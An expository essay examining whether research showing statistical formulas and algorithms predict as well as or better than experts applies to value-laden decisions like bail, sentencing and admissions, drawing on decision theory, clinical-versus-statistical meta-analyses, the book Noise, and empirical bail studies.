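# Does evidence that algorithms predict better than people apply to value-laden decisions?

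## What a decision contains besides a prediction

For decades psychologists, statisticians and, more recently, computer scientists have compared how well algorithms and people predict outcomes such as whether a parolee will commit another crime, a patient will relapse or a borrower will default. An algorithm here is any fixed procedure that turns facts about a case into an answer, from a short scoring formula to a large machine-learning model. In most of these comparisons, the algorithm has predicted at least as well as the experts. Courts, hospitals, universities and governments still leave many decisions to people, and the law often requires them to. Whether the evidence about forecasting bears on those decisions is disputed.

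Most of the evidence that algorithms predict better than people comes from narrow prediction tasks, in which someone forecasts one defined outcome and later observes it. Researchers can score every forecast because the record of what happened provides an answer key that does not depend on anyone's opinion. A value-laden decision depends both on what will happen and on how the decision-maker weighs competing goods. A reserved decision is one that law, custom or policy requires a person to make. Many reserved decisions are value-laden, but not all are, and firms hand plenty of value-laden decisions to software without much thought.

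### Prediction, payoffs and authority

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) separates the parts of a decision using the example of a bank that must approve or refuse a doubtful card payment. If the bank knew whether the payment was genuine, it would need to know little else. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how much it would lose by turning away an honest customer and how much it would lose by paying a thief, and a forecast of fraud includes neither amount.

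Agrawal and his two co-authors describe a decision-maker who chooses an action *x* without knowing the state of the world, θ, and receives a payoff *u(x, θ)*. A prediction gives a better estimate of how likely each state is. Textbook decision theory takes *u* as given and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The three economists ask how anyone comes to know *u*, and they call the effort of finding out "judgment". A scan might show a mass in the liver with a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign, a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance of not being real. Somebody still has to work out what a biopsy and doing nothing are each worth in each of those three cases. Since "judgment" in ordinary speech also covers forecasting, "payoff" is the safer word for how good or bad someone takes a result to be, relative to the other results.

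Prediction and decision-making are often done by different people. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, point out that these people may work in different departments or even different companies. In a loan system, the modeller tries to forecast repayment accurately. The lender also considers the interest rate and the bank's business strategy, and is responsible for what happens to the applicant. An accurate forecast is therefore not enough to make a lending decision a good one.

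A decision also involves authority. The card example hides this because nobody doubts that the bank may decide, but in other cases people do question the decision-maker's right. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) gives the example of a regulator's fine. A mathematical model can represent the fine as a single number to optimize, but real fines result from deliberation within an agency that has the power to impose them. The model assumes a decision-maker with a set of options, so it leaves out who is in control and whether they should be. Legitimacy here means the right of a person or body to make a decision that binds others, and finding the best number does not create that right.

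### A bail decision worked through

Suppose that the police have arrested someone, and a judge must choose between jail and release until the trial. Let *p* be the chance that the defendant reoffends if released. Let *C_D* be the cost of detaining someone who would not have reoffended, and *C_R* the cost of releasing someone who does. Correct decisions, for simplicity, cost nothing. Then:

- the expected cost of detaining is (1 − *p*) × *C_D*;
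- the expected cost of releasing is *p* × *C_R*.

Detention has the lower expected cost when *p* × *C_R* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C_D*. Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p* × (*C_D* + *C_R*) > *C_D*, and so the rule is:

**detain when *p* > *C_D* / (*C_D* + *C_R*).**

A judge who thinks a wrongful release is four times as bad as a needless detention has a threshold of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. A colleague who thinks the two errors are equally bad has a threshold of 0.5. For a defendant with *p* = 0.3, the first judge calculates an expected harm of 0.7 from detention and 1.2 from release, so she would detain the defendant. Her colleague calculates 0.7 and 0.3, and would release the defendant. Both judges accept the same forecast, so they would still disagree if a better algorithm confirmed that the true figure is exactly 0.3.

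A tool that sorts defendants into "will reoffend" and "will not" needs a probability threshold, which depends on how bad a missed offender is relative to a false alarm. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) leaves that ratio to "stakeholders". If a missed offender is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.33. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed offender, it is 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 weights the two errors equally, even if nobody chose that weighting deliberately. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes one half as well motivated when the losses from the two errors are identical and the prediction model is correctly specified.

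The arithmetic of the bail rule also applies to verdicts. In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan proposed that a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + *Dg*/*Di*), where *Dg* is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and *Di* the harm of convicting an innocent one. If convicting the innocent is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 0.91. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* (2012) point out that these harms differ between crimes and between defendants, so what counts as reasonable doubt would seem to vary too. The notes also warn that calculating case by case can give the wrong answer, even the conviction of someone known to be innocent, and that one has to consider how repeated use of the procedure affects the legal system as a whole.

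The formula is a simplification that leaves out, for example, the harm of jailing someone who would have offended. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) includes that harm. If detention does harm *c* and preventing a crime has benefit *b*, the paper's rule is to detain when *p* exceeds *c*/*b*. When preventing a crime is worth twice the harm of detention, the threshold is 0.5. Putting the same two-to-one ratio into the simpler rule gives a threshold of one third. (The two rules agree if *C_R* means the harm of the crime minus the harm of the detention that would have prevented it.) A defendant with a 0.4 probability of offending would therefore be released under the paper's rule and detained under the simpler one. If *c* is larger than *b*, the paper's threshold is above 1, so even a certain prediction of crime would not justify detention.

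Philosophers have a deeper worry, that some of what is at stake may not be a cost. Needless detention harms the defendant, but it also arguably violates a right, and Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, leaves open how to balance the risk of violating rights against the risk of harm. Families and neighbours suffer from detentions, and other people suffer from the crimes of those released, so someone must decide how much weight to give each group's claims. Long concludes that "decision thresholds are value-laden" whichever theory one prefers. That seems right. Replacing the expected-cost rule with a more refined one makes the values harder to write down, and the forecast still does not supply them.

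American bail practice separates the prediction from the rest of the decision. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool that many courts use, estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. A grid called the release conditions matrix then links the scores to levels of supervision. In *Responsible Use of the PSA*, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research asks local policymakers and community members to base this grid on "their shared values and priorities" and their available resources. The organisation also tells courts to leave detention recommendations out of the grid, and says a score should never justify detention on its own. According to its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, the grid applies only after a judicial officer has decided to release the defendant.

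In the federal courts, that officer's role comes from statute. Under the U.S. Code (2024), a "judicial officer" issues the order for release or detention, and a more accurate score would not change who must issue it. The Justice Department's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* lists what the officer must consider, including the nature of the offence, the weight of the evidence and the defendant's character and family ties.

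### Three reasons for reserving a decision

People who want a human being to decide may have quite different things in mind.

Some people who call a decision value-laden mean that it involves contested values. Suppose a town has money either to keep its library open on Sundays or to repair a road. Residents might all accept the same estimates of how many people will use the library and how many will use the road, and still vote differently because they disagree about how much each use matters.

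Others are thinking of legitimacy. At a football match a spectator behind the goal may see better than the referee whether the ball crossed the line. There is nothing to weigh and the rule is perfectly clear, but the spectator cannot award the goal. The players have agreed to be bound by the referee. (Theories of where such authority comes from, and whether a machine could have it, are a large subject of their own.)

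The remaining reason is that nobody has defined the goal. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, uses the standard example of college admissions. A college could train a model to predict applicants' grades and admit those with the highest predictions. Grades would then be the target, meaning the outcome the model is built to predict. But admissions officers also want students with varied interests who will contribute to the college, and ranking applicants by predicted grades would favor people who take easy classes. An omitted payoff is anything the officers rightly care about that the target leaves out. The officers may be unable to list all the omitted payoffs, let alone weight them. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) describe human judgment as what people exercise when they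 cannot state the objective in a form that a programmer could code.

These reasons often occur together, but each can occur without the others. The two bail judges can each state a threshold, yet their goals conflict. Someone looking for a flat to live in alone has the right to choose and nobody to disagree with, but she may not know what she wants until she sees it. The goal-line call involves only authority. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Careful questioning might help the flat-hunter list requirements that a program could apply. The judges already know their requirements, but a vote of the legislature might settle which threshold they must use. A better camera behind the goal would not give its owner the referee's authority to make the call.

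A committee may also be able to define a goal that it has so far left undefined. According to the textbook chapter, having to name a target has some merit because it can reveal a choice that the committee would otherwise make without stating it. The chapter also warns that the committee may settle for whatever target it has data on.

### What it would mean for the evidence to transfer

A finding transfers if it also holds for a different kind of task. Algorithms often estimate quantities like *p* more accurately than people do, and the question of transfer is whether this gives good reason to expect an algorithm to make value-laden decisions better too, such as whether to detain this defendant. If it does, we also need to know which part of the decision it applies to: the estimate of *p*, the choice between a threshold of 0.2 and one of 0.5, or the question of who should choose. Estimates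 can be checked against rearrest records, so a better estimate is a more accurate one. There are no comparable records for checking a threshold, so anyone who thinks that an algorithm sets thresholds better must first explain what "better" means. They might answer that the algorithm's thresholds are more consistent, or closer to what people would endorse after reflection.

One simple view is that the evidence applies to value-laden decisions because people make errors in those too. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman defended a strong version of this view in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019). He was replying to the idea that evaluating outcomes is uniquely human, and saw no reason to reserve that task for people. Human choices suffer from noise, which is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. People respond differently when they see the same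 thing twice. He argued that a program that had observed a person's choices could apply that person's own preferences without the noise, and so choose better for them.

Consistency is a good argument for using a program when one person makes all the choices. If a judge detains defendants at a risk threshold of 0.2 in the morning and 0.5 after lunch, and would be embarrassed to learn it, a program that held her to one threshold would help her. The argument does not extend to two judges who steadily apply 0.2 and 0.5, each for reasons she can defend. A program fitted to both might always use 0.35, and neither judge would have any reason to think that threshold correct. Consistency is valuable, but it does not make a compromise correct or justify imposing it on the judges.

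Values are not predictions, but the evidence is still relevant to value-laden decisions because people apply their values to forecasts, and a bad forecast can lead someone with good values to a bad decision. A judge who takes a defendant's risk to be 0.6 when it is really 0.1 will jail someone whom either judge would release if she knew the true risk. Better forecasts can also end a disagreement about what to do without changing anyone's values. Suppose a crude score puts a hundred defendants at 0.3, so that the two judges disagree about every one of them. A finer score puts seventy of them at 0.1 and thirty at about 0.77. The judges now agree on all hundred cases, with the same thresholds as before.

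No one has shown that algorithms can't determine payoffs either. Agrawal and his co-authors assumed in their model that only humans could do so, because no AI at the time could infer people's preferences. But one can try to predict what someone would choose. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Pink go further and propose algorithms as "thought partners" that help people move towards what they would choose with full information and their most considered judgment. Experiments are needed to test whether any program can do that. Even if a program did it perfectly for each of the two judges, one might still, on reflection, want 0.2 and the other 0.5.

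## Meta-analyses of statistical formulas and expert judgment

The evidence that formulas can estimate a figure like *p* at least as well as experts goes back to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the study. Burgess scored 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age and whether he had held a job, as 0 or 1 and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions, but they could answer "uncertain", while Burgess made a prediction about everyone. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for Burgess's sum. When they expected a violation, they were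 right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the sum.

### Meehl's contest

Burgess's study is the earliest in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the 1954 book in which the American psychologist Paul Meehl set the terms of the debate. Meehl used "clinical prediction" to mean whatever a specialist concludes from thinking a case over, and "statistical prediction" to mean a fixed calculation from past rates. In a fair comparison, both methods used the same information, the question had only a few possible answers, and someone counted how often each method was right over many cases. Recht points out that Meehl still thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions.

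In each of the roughly twenty comparisons that existed by 1954, the formula predicted as well as the clinicians or better, according to Grove and Meehl (1996) in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

Clinicians objected that they notice things no table includes, and Meehl himself gave the best-known example. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, so the chance of a visit this Friday, based on a table, is 0.9. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg will put the chance near zero. Meehl accepted that people can spot such exceptions. He asked only that someone count how often they are right when they think they have spotted one, and that everyone ignore their judgment in these cases if the table does better.

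Recht argues that this demand almost guarantees that the formula will win. Suppose that many defendants have identical files and that 30 per cent of them reoffend. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a new offence, 0 for none), so lower is better. A forecast of 0.3 for everyone scores 0.21, the lowest score that any single number can achieve. A clinician who says 0.1 for half of the defendants and 0.5 for the rest, with no way of telling who will reoffend, scores 0.25. When both sides use the same file and are compared on average scores, the best possible forecast is the past rate among similar people, provided that the future resembles the past.

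Recht concludes that statistical rules win "almost by definition", which slightly overstates the case. The derivation concerns the best possible rule for a given file. Researchers still had to run the comparisons to find out whether a crude sum of 21 points would come close to that rule, and whether the file contained what matters.

Doctors, for instance, often know more than the file contains. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied emergency patients with bleeding in the gut and grouped those who had the same score on a standard risk scale. In most groups, the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge still helped to predict which patients would come to harm. The score alone was highly competitive with the doctors, and the two together could do better than either. Alur and colleagues could establish this because they had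 a record of which patients had come to harm.

### The size of the advantage

Later researchers pooled the comparisons in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. The best known, by William Grove and colleagues (2000), covers 136 studies in medicine and psychology, and the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. In Recht's summary, the formula was clearly better in 46 per cent of the comparisons, the two sides were close in 48 per cent, and the clinicians were clearly better in under 6 per cent. (Recht gives the margin for "clearly" as five percentage points, but Grove's paper puts it at nine or ten.)

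Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) searched 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners and found 67 studies. In the most rigorous of these, which supplied 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13 per cent more accurate than clinicians. Recht reports that the formulas did better in 52 per cent of comparisons, the two were roughly equal in 38 per cent, and the clinicians did better in 10 per cent. Experts roughly matched or beat the formulas in nearly half of the comparisons, so the safest conclusion from both reviews is that a well-made formula is seldom worse than an expert.

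Hiring and university admissions are closer to the decisions that people like to reserve for human judgment. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. It measured how strongly formulas' and experts' assessments of applicants correlated with the applicants' later results, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

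| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts predicted better than the formula in only one of the 25 samples, a group of 38 students. They knew the jobs and organisations in question, and in many studies they had more information about the applicants than the formula used. Drawing on earlier reviews, Kuncel and colleagues explain the result by saying that people are good at gathering information but less good at combining it. The averages may overstate the formulas' advantage, because a formula fits the data that produced it better than it will fit new data. Under the strictest correction for this, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts still did not predict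 better than the formulas.

### Only questions with a recorded answer could enter

Kuncel and colleagues included a study only if it correlated both the formula's results and the experts' judgments with the same criterion, the later result that stood for success. The teams led by Grove and Ægisdóttir compared accuracy, which also requires known correct answers. A parole board might ask whether a man has served long enough for what he did. No later event shows whether the board answered correctly, so no study of that question could have qualified.

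The reviews set out to study prediction, so they covered only questions that researchers could score. In Grove's review, clinicians failed to clearly outperform the formulas in about 94 per cent of comparisons. The review provides no estimate of how they would compare on questions that researchers could not score.

The need for a criterion also affected how researchers scored the value-laden decisions that the meta-analyses did include. The analysis by Kuncel and colleagues includes a 1971 study of graduate admissions by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with students' later academic achievement, compared with 0.40 for a formula, although the committee's figure comes from only 23 students. If the committee's ratings also reflected payoffs that the achievement measure omitted, such as giving someone a second chance, the scoring counted these as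 errors. The formula may still have chosen the better class overall, but a correlation with achievement can't establish whether it did.

Accuracy scores also involve payoffs in a less obvious way, because an overall count of errors treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, just as a threshold of 0.5 does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. A formula catches 95 of the cases and raises 300 false alarms, while a doctor catches 85 and raises 90. The formula makes 305 errors and the doctor 105, but the formula does less harm if missing a case is more than 21 times as bad as a false alarm.

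Some of the criteria were themselves opinions. Kuncel and colleagues measured job performance by supervisors' ratings, so the formulas were predicting what a supervisor would later think of an employee. Supervisors can be mistaken or unfair, so their ratings are not strictly a set of correct answers. The result still gives some support to applying the evidence to value-laden decisions, because it suggests that formulas can forecast people's evaluations, and not only events like arrests. It does not show whether those evaluations should guide the decision.

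Meta-analyses of language models also depend on studies that have a correct answer to score against. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* (Takita et al., 2025) pooled 83 studies of medical diagnosis, which judged answers against a reference diagnosis. It found no significant difference between the models and physicians overall, but expert physicians did better than the models. The models in those studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. Stronger models would score higher, but researchers would still need a reference diagnosis to score them.

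### Formulas that copy an expert

The best argument that this evidence applies to value-laden decisions concerns consistency. Suppose an admissions officer has rated 200 applicants. A statistician can work out how much weight she gives, on average, to grades, test scores and letters, and then apply those weights to new applicants. The resulting formula, called a model of the judge, often predicts better than she does, even though its weights come only from her own ratings.

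Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out the conditions under which this should happen. He then tested the idea on clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using a personality test. Models of the psychologists' judgments were generally more accurate than the psychologists themselves. The result held when he built the models from a small set of cases and compared them with the psychologists on new ones.

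An equation from research on judgment explains how a copy can beat the original. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give it as:

*r* = *G* × *R_e* × *R_s* + *C* × √(1 − *R_s*²) × √(1 − *R_e*²)

Here *r* is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes. *R_e* is how well the best weighted sum of the facts predicts the outcomes, and *G* is how closely predictions from the expert's usual weights match those from the best weights. *R_s* is how consistently she applies her usual weights. *C* is positive if her departures from those weights reflect insight, as they would if she had noticed a broken leg.

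The model never departs from the weights, so its correlation with the outcomes is *G* × *R_e*. An expert with *G* = 0.9, *R_e* = 0.7, *R_s* = 0.8 and *C* = 0.05 has a correlation of about 0.53, while her model has a correlation of 0.63. She would need a *C* of about 0.29 to match her model, but Kuncel and colleagues report that *C* is typically zero or very small, which means that most departures from the weights are noise.

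Models usually predict better than people, but the average gain may be small. Kaufmann and Wittmann pooled 35 studies containing 52 tasks, from diagnosing heart disease to forecasting hail, and models of people's judgments predicted better than the people themselves in 42 tasks. On average, a model's correlation with the outcome was 0.07 higher than the person's. The gain was 0.12 over novices but 0.03 over experts, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.10 for experts, so a model of an expert may on average be no improvement. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the tasks for unreliable measurement and other flaws, the overall gain rose to 0.23. The true overall gain is therefore uncertain, though it probably isn't negative.

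Four of the 52 tasks used another person's judgment as the criterion, which makes them the closest to evaluation. The average gain on these four was 0.03, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.25. In one, general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant agreed with a guideline expert slightly more often than models of the practitioners did. Four tasks are too few to show whether modeling an expert's judgment helps when the criterion is also an opinion.

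Dawes went further than Goldberg in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He presented evidence that even crude weights, whether chosen by feel or all set equal, beat intuition at predicting a numerical outcome from numerical facts. Applying the same weights to every case seems to matter most. Kuncel and colleagues similarly advise that employers with too little data to fit a formula let several experts set the weights, then apply them mechanically.

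A college could make its admissions decisions more consistent if it decided how much weight to give academic promise and hardship, and used the same weights for every applicant. But the choice of weights would matter more here than in the predictions Dawes studied. He could call crude weights good enough because they predicted the outcome well, and changing the weights on grades and test scores often makes little difference to the ranking because the two tend to rise and fall together. Applicants with more promise may have faced less hardship, however. A college that weights the two equally could then admit different people from one that weights promise three times as heavily, and most of the disagreement would be about which weights to use.

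A statistician can build a model of a judge from past judgments alone, without knowing the correct answers, so in that respect the method is easy to apply to value-laden decisions. The evidence that the model improves on the judge is harder to apply, because Goldberg needed the patients' actual diagnoses to compare the model's accuracy with the judges'.

### Measuring noise without an answer key

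Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein tried to close this gap in their book *Noise* (2021). They pointed out that one can detect a problem in people's judgments without knowing the right answer, by measuring how much the judgments vary, just as one can measure the scatter of shots from the back of a target, where the bullseye doesn't show. They had underwriters at an insurance company price the same cases independently. Executives expected differences of around 10 per cent, but the typical difference between two underwriters was 55 per cent. The book also describes a 1981 survey in which 208 American federal judges considered 16 hypothetical cases. The judges agreed unanimously on whether to impose a prison term in only three of them.

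An organisation can also reduce noise without an answer key, by adopting guidelines, by averaging independent opinions or by using an algorithm that treats identical files identically. Whether the decisions get better is harder to establish. The usual argument relies on a formula for average squared error:

**mean squared error = bias² + noise².**

Bias is the gap between the average judgment and the right answer, and noise is the spread of judgments around their own average. Suppose the right sentence for some crime is five years, and two judges give three and seven. Their average is correct, so the bias is zero. Each judge is two years from the average, so the noise is 2 and the mean squared error is 4. If both judges gave the same sentence, the noise would be zero, but the error would be 1 if they chose four years and 9 if they chose eight. In this example, a uniform sentence reduces the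 error only if it lies between three and seven years, and no one can check that without knowing the right sentence.

Defenders of noise reduction can reply that eight years is an unfair example because it lies outside the range of sentences the judges were already giving. If the uniform sentence is the judges' own average, the noise disappears and the bias doesn't change, so mean squared error must fall whatever the right sentence is. Suppose the right sentence is nine years. Judges who give three and seven years have a mean squared error of 20, and a uniform sentence of five years lowers it to 16. We can calculate this drop of 4 without knowing the right sentence. This is a good argument for applying the evidence to value-laden decisions, and it holds for any model that reproduces the average judgment.

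The guarantee holds only for quantities, such as years or money, and only when an error twice as large is at least twice as bad. Value-laden decisions often don't meet these conditions. For example, the guarantee doesn't cover yes-or-no decisions. If six judges out of ten would jail a defendant who ought to go free, a randomly assigned judge has a 40% chance of deciding correctly, but a uniform rule that follows the majority is certain to decide wrongly.

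The other condition is that one right answer exists for all the judges. Suppose one judge gives three years because she thinks prison should mainly reform people, and her colleague gives seven because she thinks it should mainly match the harm done. If each has applied her own principle correctly, each has an error of zero by her own standard. A uniform sentence of five years would have a squared error of 4 by both standards. Kahneman and his co-authors acknowledge this difficulty and restrict the error formula to predictive judgments, because "error" has no clear meaning without a true value to measure it from.

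Some of the variation between judges may therefore be reasonable disagreement, which should not count as noise, since noise is defined as unwanted variation. *Noise* distinguishes between differences in judges' overall harshness, differences in their harshness about particular crimes, and changes in how the same judge would decide the same case from day to day. Hardly anyone defends the day-to-day variation, which a model of a single judge removes. Lasting differences between judges are harder to classify, because a statistician can measure their size but cannot calculate which ones reflect prejudice and which reflect a defensible view about punishment.

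Courts often assign judges by lot, so a defendant may serve four years longer under one judge than another because of a draw that has nothing to do with the crime. Even if both judges are reasonable, the defendant can fairly ask why the draw should matter so much. This complaint is about equal treatment, so it has force whatever the correct sentence is. Of the arguments for consistency, it applies best to value-laden decisions.

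The principle of treating like cases alike does not favour any particular sentence. Giving eight years in every such case would be as consistent as giving five. Nor does the principle specifically favour algorithms, since a legislature could publish a sentencing table or a court could have three judges hear each case. Someone must also decide which cases are alike. Two defendants with identical files may differ in ways that nobody recorded, such as remorse or a sick parent at home. One judge may give three years and another seven because they disagree about whether those things should count.

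## Records of real decisions in courts and hospitals

The meta-analyses compared how well experts and formulas predict. Courts and hospitals keep records of what people decided and some of what happened next. Economists use these records to estimate how the results would have changed if an algorithm had made the decisions.

Replaying past bail decisions with an algorithm is difficult because the records show whether a defendant missed a court date only if a judge released him. This problem is called selective labels. The judge may also have cared about outcomes the algorithm doesn't predict, called omitted payoffs, and the algorithm could do worse on those even if it does better on missed court dates. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) says that the older psychological comparisons largely ignored selective labels and, to a lesser degree,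 omitted payoffs. The paper's analysis of bail decisions in New York City tries to deal with both.

### Replaying bail decisions in New York

Between November 2008 and November 2013, New York judges decided whether to release 758,027 arrested people before trial. State law required the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. They released 73.6 per cent of defendants, and 15.2 per cent of those released missed a court date. A study of these decisions calls this outcome "crime" for convenience, so its headline crime figures refer to missed court dates.

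Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on released defendants, whose behaviour after release was known. It used each person's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The method builds many small decision trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers then used the algorithm to estimate the risk for defendants it had not been trained on, and simulated a rule that jails the riskiest people first.

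If the algorithm's rule jailed as many people as the judges did, missed court dates would fall by 24.7 per cent. If it allowed as many missed court dates as the judges did, the share of defendants in jail would fall by 42 per cent, from 26.4 to 15.4 per cent. Both figures hold only if judges follow the rule in every case, which they probably would not.

These results don't depend on how bad a missed court date is relative to a needless detention. A judge with a risk threshold of 0.2 and a colleague with a threshold of 0.5 should both welcome fewer missed court dates for the same number of people in jail. If they care only about those two numbers, both should consider the algorithm better. But the algorithm may not be better by both judges' standards if they also care about who is in jail.

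The simulation requires an estimate of what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. This assumption fails if judges noticed something that the files left out. In the study's example, judges never release young defendants with gang tattoos because they know the tattoos signal a high risk. The release data would then include only young people without tattoos, and the simulation would wrongly treat those with tattoos as equally safe.

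When the algorithm would jail someone whom a judge released, the record shows what that person did after release. The researchers used this to compare lenient and strict judges. Cases went to whichever judge was working that day, so judges in the same courthouse at the same time of year saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 829 of every 1,000 defendants, and the next fifth released 763. The researchers could therefore start with the 829, whose behaviour is all on record, have the algorithm choose 66 of them to jail, and compare the remaining 763 with the 763 whom the stricter judges released.

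The stricter judges' extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9 per cent. The algorithm's 66 extra detentions reduced them by 20.1 per cent, and 28 were enough to match the judges' reduction.

The same comparison helps to separate errors of prediction from differences in values. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk, or may be reluctant to jail people. If strict judges differed from lenient ones only in how much risk they would accept, the extra people they jailed would be the riskiest of those the lenient judges released. All the extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third of them did. The rest were of defendants with lower predicted risk, while the judges released people whose predicted risk was much higher.

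This test would mislead if the most lenient judges were unusually good at reading signs that the files omit. If so, the people they released should have behaved better than people with similar files whom stricter judges released, but Kleinberg and colleagues found no such difference. They also ran the full simulation assuming, very pessimistically, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The algorithm still reduced missed court dates by about 14 per cent, or the jail population by about 19 per cent.

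The researchers found similar results in records of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, where most judges also had to consider the risk of a new arrest. With the same number of defendants in jail, missed court dates and rearrests together would have fallen by 18.8 per cent if the algorithm had decided whom to release. The records did not identify the judges, so the researchers could not repeat their comparison of lenient and strict judges.

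### Testing for omitted payoffs

Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model that predicted, from the files alone, whom the judges would jail, much as Goldberg had modelled clinical psychologists. When the model chose the 66 extra people to jail, missed court dates fell by 13.4 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent when the judges chose. The researchers conclude that whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, such as a mood or a defendant's appearance, was mostly noise.

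But a judge who releases a defendant because he has a sick parent at home also departs from her usual pattern. If such defendants miss court at least as often as others, her mercy will look like noise in this test. We can call it an error only if we know that her sole aim was to get people to return to court.

The researchers therefore checked other outcomes that judges might care about. Judges may have been trying to prevent violence, although state law told them to consider only missed court dates. With the same number of people in jail, rearrests were 11.1 per cent lower under the algorithm than under the judges, and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery were 13.3 per cent lower. An algorithm trained specifically on those three crimes reduced rearrests for them by 57.3 per cent.

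Judges may also have been trying to limit racial disparities. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9 per cent of the people the judges jailed and 90.1 per cent of those the algorithm would jail. When the researchers stopped the algorithm from jailing more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it lost almost none of its advantage. These results are strong evidence against two specific objections, because someone who cares about violence or racial balance as well as missed court dates could still prefer the algorithm's choices.

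The records contained nothing about jobs or families, so Kleinberg and colleagues relied on an indirect test for these. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on statistical predictions, and their decisions moved towards the guidelines. The researchers reason that judges who were already balancing everything they cared about would have ignored the guidelines.

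A judge may follow an algorithm's recommendation because it protects her from blame, even if it tells her nothing new about the defendant. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent, which Albright attributes to the recommendation making mistakes less damaging to the judge.

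Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because judges deciding it have few aims beyond the outcome being predicted, and they warn against extending their result to sentencing. When choosing a sentence, a judge may also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, none of which the data measure. They say it would be "foolish" to conclude that being able to predict reoffending is enough to improve sentences.

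### Judges who can overrule an algorithm

The New York study simulated an algorithm that judges did not have, whereas *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could reject it. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges jailed 12 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54 per cent of those whom it recommended detaining.

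By law, these judges could consider facts about a defendant only as evidence of the risk of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest). They could not, for example, hold a defendant's refusal to admit guilt against him. They were also supposed to release most people. Their legal task was therefore almost entirely to predict misconduct accurately, though they had some freedom to decide how much risk to accept.

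To keep that freedom from distorting the results, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them, or 15 per cent, commit misconduct. The researchers set the algorithm to release the 800 defendants with the lowest scores. If 104 of those would commit misconduct, the algorithm's rate is 13 per cent, so the judge's choices have added two percentage points to the misconduct rate.

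A more lenient judge might release 900 people because she thinks jail does more harm. If she ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, she will release the same people as an algorithm set to release 900. The misconduct rate among those released will be the same for both, so her leniency will not make her look less skilled in the comparison.

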